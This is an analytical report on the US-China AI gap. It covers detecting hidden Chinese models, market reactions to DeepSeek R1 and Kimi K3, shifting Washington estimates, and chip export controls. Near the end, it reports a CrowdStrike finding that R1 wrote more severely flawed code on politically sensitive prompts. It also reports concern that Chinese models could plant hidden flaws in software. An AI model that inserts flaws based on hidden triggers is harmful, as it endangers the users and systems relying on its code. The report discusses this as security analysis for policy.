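*China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) cites a Reuters report that officials from China's Ministry of Commerce had met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including ones not yet released. The mention of unreleased models is weak evidence of a secret stockpile, because every active laboratory has a next model in preparation. But if China adopted such limits, foreigners would wait longer to see each Chinese model, and the observed lag would grow even if Chinese laboratories were progressing as fast as before.

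A rival also can't take much comfort from the lack of leaks about hidden models. According to Gordon, analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies expected. Experts could easily miss a model that a government wants to hide if they fail to foresee those that companies are about to publish.

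A military or state laboratory would have no customers or investors to impress, so its work might not appear at all. But for China to be secretly level with the United States, such a laboratory would need a long head start over Moonshot. On scaling01's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about 5.3 months behind released US models. If US laboratories hold their models for 3.5 months before release, the true lag is nearly nine months. The secret laboratory would have had to reach Kimi K3's level by late October 2025, about two weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model that CAISI knew of. It is possible but unlikely that a laboratory got that far ahead while competing with Moonshot and others for the same chips and engineers.

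A secret specialist model would be much easier to make. The Chinese military could download Kimi K3, like anyone else, and train it further on hacking or intelligence work. For V3, the final stages of training took only 0.2% of the chip time. Even if a specialist needed a hundred times that share, it would take far less chip time than a new model. Foreign governments should therefore worry more about hidden skill in a few military subjects than about a hidden Chinese lead in general ability.

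### Other ways to look for hidden models

Training a large model takes chips, buildings, electricity and people, and each of these leaves traces. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. This limits the size of a hidden cluster, but a developer needs far fewer than a million chips to train a strong model. DeepSeek used 2,048 for V3. At the speed those chips achieved, 10,000 of them could do the amount of pretraining guessed earlier for Kimi K3 in about five weeks. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a site with 100,000 chips difficult to hide, but does not rule one out.

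*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, argues that even classified programmes will probably have bought their chips through channels that leave records. Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad make those records less complete. A bigger problem is that the records show who owns a chip but not what it computes, so a company such as Alibaba could train a secret model on chips it is known to have.

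Satellites can photograph large data centres and the power lines that supply them, but smaller sites are harder to identify. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts, plus power for cooling and other equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, so a secret site of this size could pass for an ordinary one. It also notes that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so the same training run needs less and less electricity. A government could also generate the power covertly, with a reactor like those on aircraft carriers. Analysts can also see a threat where there is none. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who notice China stockpiling advanced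 chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

Job advertisements and research papers show who is working on what. If several leading researchers in one field suddenly stopped publishing, they might have joined a secret project, but they might equally have joined a company that doesn't want to help its competitors. The Chinese military advertises some of its purchases, which can reveal what kinds of AI it wants, but it can keep the most sensitive contracts secret.

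Spies and intercepted messages could reveal a hidden model directly. AI Frontiers argues that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones. Their staff may also be getting harder to reach. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that leading AI staff at such companies need official approval to go abroad, though Reuters could not verify it. A single well-placed source can confirm that one laboratory has a secret model, but cannot rule out secret models at all the others.

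All these methods work best against a very large secret project that needs its own data centre. They work badly against a modest project inside a known company, and hardly at all against someone adapting a published model.

### The missile gap and the Top500 list

Governments have misjudged hidden capabilities in both directions. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range nuclear missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. American analysts had only patchy photographs of Soviet territory, so they relied heavily on guesses about how many missiles Soviet factories could build. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged high guesses by boasting. In June 1961 a US National Intelligence Estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at 50 to 100. By September, satellites had photographed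 many more possible launch sites, and a new estimate cut the number to between 10 and 25, which put the United States ahead.

An analyst who counts China's chips and assumes that many of them are training secret models would be repeating this mistake, because a country does not always build what it could. The mistake would also be harder to correct, because satellites can photograph a missile launcher but not a secret model's weights, which could fit on a single hard drive, as Kimi K3's would.

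The Top500 list of supercomputers led people to the opposite error. Twice a year it ranks the world's fastest machines by their speed on a standard calculation, but it includes only those whose owners submit results. Chinese machines topped it for several years up to 2017. Tom's Hardware reports that China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, after the United States put trade restrictions on some Chinese supercomputing organisations. The Express Tribune (2026) dates the halt to 2023. The earlier date is more convincing for the fastest machines, because the South China Morning Post had reported by 2022 that China had completed three prototype exascale computers and was disclosing less about them than the list requires. Exascale computers do at least a billion billion calculations per second.

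Until June 2026, the TOP500 list of supercomputers included no Chinese exascale computer. Specialists believed that at least two existed, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, because they had appeared in papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, said that Chinese researchers had told him they were not allowed to submit their machines, and that the aim was to avoid American attention. For about five years, the list understated China's computing capability.

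China then chose to show one machine, a Shenzhen supercomputer called LineShine. It debuted in first place on the TOP500 list in June 2026 at 2.198 exaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). No other large Chinese system had joined it by November, according to TOP500 (2026). LineShine uses only conventional processors, and Tom's Hardware does not consider it a leading machine for training AI. Experts cited by The Express Tribune thought China mainly wanted recognition for its chip design. The list is also missing American machines. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, said LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies entered their machines.

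China's supercomputing centres lost no customers by staying off the Top500, whereas Moonshot or DeepSeek would lose business by hiding their best models. But if Beijing adopted the limits its officials discussed in 2026, open releases could become as misleading about China's capability as the Top500. Chinese companies would still publish models, and evaluators would still measure how far behind those models were, but the best ones would be missing. Scientific papers revealed the hidden supercomputers. The equivalent clue to a hidden AI model would be a Chinese proof, discovery or cyberattack that no released Chinese model could produce.

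## How investors read DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

American share indices fell by almost exactly the same amount after R1 and after Kimi K3, but different companies lost money in the two cases. This suggests that investors were thinking mostly about the cost of AI and competition between firms, rather than about China catching up.

### The same fall, different losers

Marco Taboga, of Italy's central bank, compared the two episodes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. He measured the change in closing prices from Friday 24 to Monday 27 January 2025 for R1, which is one day of trading, and from 15 to 17 July 2026 for Kimi K3, which is two. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, so for them he used futures contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges, which let people bet on what the shares will be worth. He warns that thin trading may make these prices less informative.

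| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, large US companies | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100, mostly technology | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX, semiconductor companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No figure | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No figure | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
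| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a single day in January 2025, the largest such loss for any company in American stock-market history, according to the BBC's *It shocked the market but has China's DeepSeek changed AI?*.

Taboga argues that investors took R1 as news about the cost of producing AI. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, and DeepSeek's reported training costs were also tiny by American standards. If companies could build and run good models so cheaply, they might buy far fewer chips than investors had assumed. Share price movements fit this explanation. Chipmakers fell sharply, and utilities, which sell electricity to data centres, fell too (Hansen and Alpert, 2025, *AI Stock Rout*). Meta, a large buyer of Nvidia's chips,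 gained. If investors had mainly feared that China was overtaking American developers, they would probably have sold Meta as well, since its open-weight models competed directly with DeepSeek's.

Moonshot made no comparable claim about cheap training, and it charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, against $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 also used many tokens to reach its answers. Running Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5. Taboga therefore sees Kimi K3 as one more credible supplier at existing prices. This slightly understates its price advantage, since it cost less than half as much to run as Fable 5, but the gap was much smaller than for R1, whose price had been 27 times lower than o1-preview's.

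A new supplier does the most damage to companies that sell little besides the same product. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until Kimi K3 appeared, and it cost only $712 to run through the same tests. The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment* cites Goldman Sachs's view that investors in Z.ai and MiniMax worried about unstable prices and about how long any Chinese company could keep the lead. Alibaba and Tencent also publish strong open models, but their shares barely moved. Taboga attributes this to their other businesses, through which they can make money from AI. Both companies have also invested in Moonshot, so they share in its success.

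### Whether investors priced China's level

Share prices did not simply follow China's technical level. If they had, a strong Chinese model should have helped Chinese developers, or at least not hurt them, but the worst losses after Kimi K3 were in Hong Kong, where Z.ai and MiniMax are listed. The size of the reaction is also a poor guide to a model's importance, since the S&P 500 moved equally after R1 and Kimi K3, while Nvidia's shares moved nearly four times as much after R1.

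Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, attributed the July losses more to national competition, arguing that Kimi K3 had shaken investors' belief that American companies could keep their lead by outspending Chinese ones on computing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fell 7% on 17 July despite reporting a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit. SoftBank, which investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9%. Alphabet and Meta also did worse than they had after R1. Fear of a shrinking American lead may well have contributed to the July losses, but it cannot explain why China's Z.ai lost a third of its value.

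Gordon also notes that DeepSeek V4 shocked markets less than R1 had, even though V4 can run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. For a government trying to judge whether China can do without American hardware, V4's ability to run on Huawei chips was more important news than R1's price.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compared yields on long-term US government bonds in the 15 trading days before and after each of 47 model releases, 23 of them open. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Among the open releases, he found no meaningful difference between Chinese and other developers. A model's quality and its closeness to the frontier didn't seem to matter either. He warns that the results rest on little data, and with only 23 open releases he could easily have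 missed a modest difference. He did, however, find a difference between open and closed models in the same small sample.

### How much of the falls came from the releases

Taboga does not try to separate the effect of each release from other news. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July investors were also marking down chip shares and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Other news could have deepened or softened the falls, so he does not treat his figures even as upper limits on the effect.

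Comparing Nvidia with the semiconductor index gives a rough correction. In January 2025 Nvidia fell about eight percentage points more than the index, and in July 2026 it fell about one point less, so there is little sign that Kimi K3 hurt Nvidia in particular.

Z.ai's 35% two-day loss may also overstate the reaction to Kimi K3. Bloomberg's *China's Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* (2026) dates the launch to Friday 17 July and reports that Z.ai fell 28% that day. The shares must therefore have lost about 10% on the Thursday, perhaps before investors in Hong Kong had heard of the model.

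Z.ai's shares were also extremely volatile, falling 45% from their peak between 29 May and 12 June, according to FT中文网's *From scarcity to execution*. Only 11.74 million shares were free to trade at the time, and early investors could sell another 25.68 million from 8 July. With so few shares available, a modest number of sellers can move the price sharply.

*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) studied R1 more carefully, using an event study. This method estimates how a share would normally have moved, given the rest of the market, and counts only the difference. Over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January, companies that supply AI models and hardware lost 4.6% on average. Companies whose managers had talked about generative AI in earlier earnings calls, and so seemed likely to use it, gained 1.2% relative to those whose managers had not. Zhao puts that gain at about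 $200 billion across 733 companies, a third of what Nvidia lost in a day.

The gain was larger for companies short of money and for those with secrets to protect. Both benefit from a free model they can run on their own machines, so investors seem to have valued R1's openness as well as its low cost. Zhao found a stronger effect among Chinese companies. R1 came out on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, which could have skewed the results, but sorting companies by how much they discussed tariffs or the election produced no similar pattern.

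*Silicon Disruption* (2025), a conference paper, also found significant losses among American semiconductor companies. These studies agree with Taboga about who lost from R1, and Zhao adds a group of winners missing from Taboga's table. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, looked beyond R1 and found that some shares usually benefit when leading developers release new models. Companies whose shares tend to rise when people use more AI beat those with the least such exposure by 1.7% in the five days around a release. After adjusting for other known influences on returns, the difference was 0.9% and only weakly significant.

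### Why investors took a week to react to R1

DeepSeek published R1 on Monday 20 January 2025, when American markets were closed for a holiday. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers paid attention immediately, while the wider public's interest peaked a week later. According to the newsletter Surface Area, experts on X had discussed who built R1, how, and what it really cost before the New York Times published an article on 23 January. American markets did not react much on Thursday or Friday.

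The mood changed over the weekend. On Friday 24 January, a blogger, Jeffrey Emanuel, posted a 12,000-word argument for betting against Nvidia, citing DeepSeek as one of several reasons. Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse* reports that he saw 35 readers the next day, before well-known investors shared the post with millions of followers. On Sunday, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Nvidia's shares fell on Monday, and American searches for DeepSeek peaked on Tuesday.

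The delay may partly reflect investors waiting for independent tests, since outsiders needed a few days to confirm that R1 was as good as DeepSeek said. But chip shares fell because of concerns about cost, and DeepSeek had published its cost figure for V3 in December, a month earlier. Nothing outsiders did in the week after R1's release could have verified that figure. The biggest change over that weekend was in how many people had heard it. The date of a market shock can therefore be a poor guide to when the evidence became available. A government that had waited for Nvidia's shares to fall would have been a week behind the specialists on R1 and a month behind anyone who had read the V3 report.

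By July 2026 investors were watching Chinese releases closely, and they reacted to Kimi K3 within about a day, though they had less evidence to judge it by. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that the model had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its performance. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so investors were relying on the company's own scores, a few outside rankings and a paid service.

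### Chip demand after the releases

Anyone who sold Nvidia in January 2025 because they expected companies to buy fewer chips was wrong. These are Nvidia's quarterly revenues, nearly all of which now come from data centres:

| Quarter ending | Revenue |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44 billion |
| October 2025 | $57 billion |
| April 2026 | $82 billion |
| July 2026 | $96 billion |

Nvidia reported data-centre sales of $51.2 billion for the October 2025 quarter, up 66% in a year. For the quarter to 26 July 2026, it reported $89.0 billion, up 117% (NVIDIA, 2026). These sales are a large part of what cloud and AI companies spend on new data centres, so that spending clearly rose after R1. Nvidia's shares had reached new highs by August 2025. A year after the crash, Reinicke wrote *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*.

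Fortune (2025) reported at the time that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, expected cheaper AI to increase demand for computing. Nadella cited the Jevons paradox, in which a technology becomes more efficient and people use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Taboga thinks this is what happened. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 64% to 23%, but use of those models still grew nearly fortyfold.

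OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, by Borri and colleagues' estimate, and some of its growth may reflect its own popularity. Four days after the crash, Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) reported that investors still expected Meta and Microsoft to spend record amounts on data centres that year. The figures show that R1 did not stop the boom, but they cannot show whether it caused any of it, because no one can know how many chips companies would have bought without R1.

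Investors may not have changed their minds as much as the $600 billion loss suggests. In the simplest valuation formula, a company is worth

next year's cash profit ÷ (required return − expected growth)

A small cut in investors' long-term growth forecast is enough to produce a fall as large as Nvidia's. Suppose a company will earn $100 billion next year, investors require a 10% return, and they expect profits to grow by 7% a year forever. The company is worth $100 billion ÷ (0.10 − 0.07), or about $3.3 trillion. If they lower their growth forecast to 6.4%, its value falls by 17%, to about $2.8 trillion.

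It is too early to say much about how Kimi K3 has affected chip demand. Moonshot launched it ten days before the July quarter ended, so Nvidia's results for that quarter cannot show its effect. Taboga had seen no decline by October, but companies plan data centres long in advance, and three months is a short time to look for one.

### Money for Chinese laboratories

Z.ai and MiniMax both listed their shares a year after R1 came out, and DeepSeek completed a $7.4 billion fundraising in July 2026, with plans to list in 2027, according to Bloomberg. R1 probably made it easier for these companies to list and raise money. Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, told the BBC that DeepSeek had shown the world that Chinese AI was competitive. But investors were investing heavily in AI companies everywhere in those eighteen months, so it is hard to estimate how much R1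 helped.

A company's benefit from its own releases is easier to see. CNBC reported that Z.ai's shares rose 30% when it released GLM-5, an open-weight model, in early 2026, and that MiniMax's rose 11% after it updated its model. In the days after Kimi K3's launch, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $30 billion for a listing in Hong Kong, up from just over $20 billion in May. Its annual recurring revenue was about $300 million.

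Moonshot's planned listing may itself have hurt Z.ai's share price. A UBS analyst cited by FT中文网 thought investors had paid so much for Z.ai and MiniMax partly because very few language-model companies were publicly traded. Moonshot was about to add another. At its peak on 29 May, Z.ai was worth $112 billion, more than 1,000 times its 2025 revenue. That was over five times Moonshot's valuation that month, although Moonshot had the better model seven weeks later.

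## How Washington's view of Chinese AI changed, and what policy followed

R1 and Kimi K3 caused alarm in Washington, while DeepSeek V4 caused very little. Estimates of how far China lagged changed less than the mood did. Before the models came out, the government was already preparing several of the policies that followed.

### Estimates before and after R1

When the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips in October 2022, some experts thought American AI was at least three years ahead of China's, according to Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026). When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people still believed American start-ups were two to three years ahead, according to The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment*, which says that R1 had caught up.

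Some officials had heard a much lower figure. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the company had told members of the National Security Council and the Department of Energy that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition (The Washington Times, 2025). According to the newspaper, R1 cast doubt on this estimate because DeepSeek was the first laboratory outside the United States to reproduce OpenAI's breakthrough in reasoning. But DeepSeek took 4 to 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, depending on the test, so the estimate does not look badly wrong. The officials may still have been surprised, since "competition" could have meant American rivals such as Google, with China assumed to be further behind.

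After DeepSeek released R1, US officials talked more about how the company had built it than about how far China lagged. Nine days after the release, Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing that DeepSeek had stolen American technology, calling its conduct "outrageous" (The Washington Times). He was offering an explanation for R1's quality rather than a new estimate of China's capability.

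The government could have published a better-informed view. A former State Department official who led AI diplomacy writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI, then under a different name, tested R1 within a week. The Commerce Department kept the results internal for months because its leaders could not decide what to do.

At the end of September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation in which DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption (NIST). Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", according to MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025). Eight months earlier, he had described DeepSeek as a successful thief. American companies had released better models since then, so the gap may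 have grown. But a commerce secretary's job includes promoting American products, so his words are weak evidence of what the government believed about the gap.

### The Sputnik comparison

The Diplomat was one of many publications to compare R1 with Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. In both cases Americans had assumed that their technological lead was safe, and a rival's public success showed that it was not. Both events also showed the least that the rival could do, since the Soviet Union needed a powerful rocket to put Sputnik into orbit and China had to be able to make a good reasoning model to release R1.

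The comparison with Sputnik fails because Americans could examine R1 themselves. They could track Sputnik and listen to its radio signal, but they could not inspect the rocket or count how many more the Soviet Union had, and that ignorance fed fears of a missile gap. Anyone could download R1 and test it the same day. American companies could also use R1, whereas none could have launched a satellite on a Soviet rocket. Microsoft announced that it would host the model for its customers.

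The uncertainty after R1 should therefore have been much shorter than after Sputnik. It lasted longer than necessary partly because the Commerce Department did not publish CAISI's results, so everyone else had to rely on DeepSeek's own scores, private testers and the stock market.

Policy after R1 differed from the national mobilisation that the comparison with Sputnik leads people to expect. Congress created NASA less than ten months after Sputnik. A year after R1, the Commerce Department relaxed its chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that the government would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China with case-by-case review. The proposal that most resembles the response to Sputnik came before R1, in 2024, when the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China,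 made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI its top recommendation.

### Why DeepSeek V4 caused little alarm

DeepSeek V4 came out on 24 April 2026. It was far more capable than R1, but about as far behind the American models as people expected. Eight days earlier, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, had told a House committee that China's best models lagged by several months or more. DeepSeek wrote that V4 trailed the frontier by about three to six months. Two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another think tank, found V4 consistent with the existing estimate of about seven months (CFR). V4 therefore gave analysts who already accepted that estimate little new information. R1 had mainly surprised people who expected such a model years later.

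American companies had also just advanced the frontier with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Chris McGuire, one of the CFR fellows, thought the gap might even be widening because American companies were using AI to speed up their research.

Not everyone agreed that China was months behind. That same April, PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* cited a Stanford report that called the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models "effectively closed". Officials could have cited the Stanford report to raise alarm about V4, or CAISI's May estimate of an eight-month gap to justify staying calm.

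The calm may have led people to miss other news in the release. DeepSeek named its training chips in the V3 report but not in the V4 report, and American officials asserted that V4 was trained on smuggled Nvidia Blackwells. Michael Horowitz, the third CFR fellow, argued that the important competition was over adoption. V4 cost at most a quarter as much as its American competitors, and people were already downloading Chinese models from Hugging Face more often than American ones, so China could gain many users even if its models stayed seven months behind.

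### Kimi K3 and the return of alarm

In the weeks before Kimi K3's release, prominent Americans estimated that China was at least six months behind in AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former "AI czar" who still advised the White House, said in June that the United States led by six to nine months (Axios).

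Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios declared the next day that America's commanding lead was gone. In a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, wrote that the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month US lead had given way to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*). McGuire disagreed, telling CFR's president in an interview that China was managing to stay six to eight months behind (Froman, 2026, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*).

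| Who | Lag before Kimi K3 | Lag after Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire (CFR) | About 7 months | 6–8 months |
| Interconnects | 6–9 months, the range then under debate | 3–5 months |
| Fedasiuk (AEI) | 6–8 months, the conventional estimate | Weeks |
| Sacks | 6–9 months | No new figure, but "at or near the frontier" on some tests |

The measurements available so far put Kimi K3 roughly three to six months behind, so Interconnects' estimate was the closest and "weeks" was an exaggeration. The lag probably shrank, but by a few months at most. Fedasiuk himself sounded less sure when he told Chow in July, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." Mowshowitz complained of a familiar pattern in which a Chinese model comes out, someone cites one impressive benchmark, and commentators conclude that America has lost its lead. He thought this reasoning had already convinced many people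 in Washington more than once and had affected policy.

Others saw no reason for alarm. An opinion piece summarised in OODA Loop's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued that Kimi K3 was good but not at the frontier, and probably lacked dangerous hacking abilities. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of the model's hacking abilities, and Lutnick cited the result as evidence of American dominance in AI.

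The test supported the claim that this model was weak at hacking, but Lutnick's conclusion about the two countries went well beyond what the test showed. A week after the test came out, Chan (2026) warned in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* that a Chinese model at the level of Mythos Preview might be "around the corner". Many people had expected that to take months or more than a year. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which could build complete attacks on its own, showed that the warning was largely right.

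Still, the government had become much faster at publishing evidence. The joint test came out a week after Kimi K3's launch, whereas the government had taken months to publish evidence on R1. It is unclear whether it can keep this up. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. CAISI's previous leader had lasted four days. The former official writing in Just Security thinks about $60 million a year would fund a strong testing programme, including regular evaluations of Chinese models.

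### How one model supported opposite policies

The day after the launch, Sacks used Kimi K3 to argue against regulating American AI. He said the United States was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and plans for federal agencies to approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests. Sacks in effect replied that China would not wait while American companies completed such tests.

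McGuire also thinks that a small American lead makes it politically difficult, and perhaps unwise, to regulate American companies, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He wants to slow China down, with much tighter controls on chips and a ban on Chinese models in American business, so that the United States has time to write good safety rules.

Sacks and McGuire therefore agree that Chinese competition gives regulation a serious downside, and Kimi K3 is evidence for that. Choosing between their policies requires knowing how much safety rules slow American companies and how much chip controls slow Chinese ones, and neither can be learned from a Chinese model's weights.

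Axios noted that Sacks had been recommending the same policy for years. McGuire's recommendation also stayed the same. He wanted tighter chip controls after V4, which he considered uncompetitive, and again after Kimi K3, which he thought was probably the best Chinese model. Their policies may be right, but neither depended much on how good the latest Chinese model was.

### Whether chip export controls work

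People have used Chinese releases to argue that American chip controls have failed, that they are working, and that they need tightening. DeepSeek trained a strong model on H800s, which Nvidia could still sell to China when DeepSeek got them. After R1, The Diplomat cited that model as evidence that the controls no longer had a "stranglehold" on Chinese AI. R1 showed that the first version of the controls left China with very useful chips, but not whether the later, tighter version would work.

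After V4, McGuire wrote that the controls were working because they had helped the United States get a seven-month lead, and that closing the loopholes could stretch it to years. After Kimi K3, he argued that China was becoming more dependent on American technology, citing the White House's allegation that Moonshot had used banned chips in Thailand. Chan instead emphasised China's own talent and resources, and noted that many people outside China had doubted that anyone could train such large models on Chinese hardware.

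All of these views are compatible with a lag of about six months. The controls may be working, if China would otherwise have been level, or they may have achieved nothing, if it would have been six months behind anyway. Companies may also be evading controls that would work if the government enforced them. Analysts can't tell which explanation is right from a released model, because it doesn't show how far behind China would be under different rules.

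Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the ban on importing advanced chips by renting them in a foreign data centre. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this, which took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence for advanced American chips that they use to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes.

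The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick found a higher risk that buyers would pass the chips on. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns and controls their customers. The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

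Early signs suggest the rule could slow Chinese model releases. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. One source said that American companies' improved defences against distillation had already delayed the model, and that the new rule could push it into 2027.

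A simple calculation shows roughly how a slower release schedule would affect the lag. Suppose Moonshot is three months behind on the day of each release. If it releases a model every six months, its lag grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows from three months to 15 and averages nine. The three-month increase in the average is a serious delay, but much less than the lead of several years that McGuire hopes for. If Moonshot also had less computing power for each model, it would start further behind and the effect would be larger. If other Chinese companies released good models in between, China's lag would grow less than Moonshot's.

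The effect of the rule will be hard to separate from that of the defences against distillation, since both may slow the same companies at the same time. Companies can also adapt. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If evaluators confirm this, Z.ai will have made up for some of the missing chips with better engineering.

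### American and Chinese open models

The Trump administration has supported American open-weight models while considering limits on Chinese ones. Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, encouraged American developers to publish their models. During the same year, officials discussed several ways to discourage Americans from using Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

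- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have largely cut them off from American technology. Z.ai is already on the list.
- The department also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about the laboratories.
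- The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, and Kimi K3 revived the discussion. On 24 July, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese firms that covertly distilled American models on an industrial scale. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, defended open models and ordinary distillation while accusing Moonshot. His distinction would let the government punish Moonshot without restricting American companies that publish weights.

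The case for limiting Chinese models rests mostly on security, and would be much the same if the models were a year behind. The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. McGuire worries that Chinese models could put flaws into American software, and that examining the weights could not rule this out. Kimi K3 made the issue more urgent because more American companies were likely to use a model that good. Cotton (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, raised the same concern in a letter to Lutnick about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models, though he maintained that the United States led in the most advanced closed models.

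McGuire wants the Commerce Department to forbid American businesses to buy AI services from Chinese companies and forbid American cloud companies to host Chinese models. He would also ban anyone in the world from running Chinese models on American chips, but individuals who downloaded a model would face no penalty. The government has taken comparable steps before. In 2024 it banned products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and in January 2025 it issued a rule against Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. The former official writing in Just Security points out that no ban can recall copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. He wants the government to publish tests first, so that any restrictions are based on evidence.

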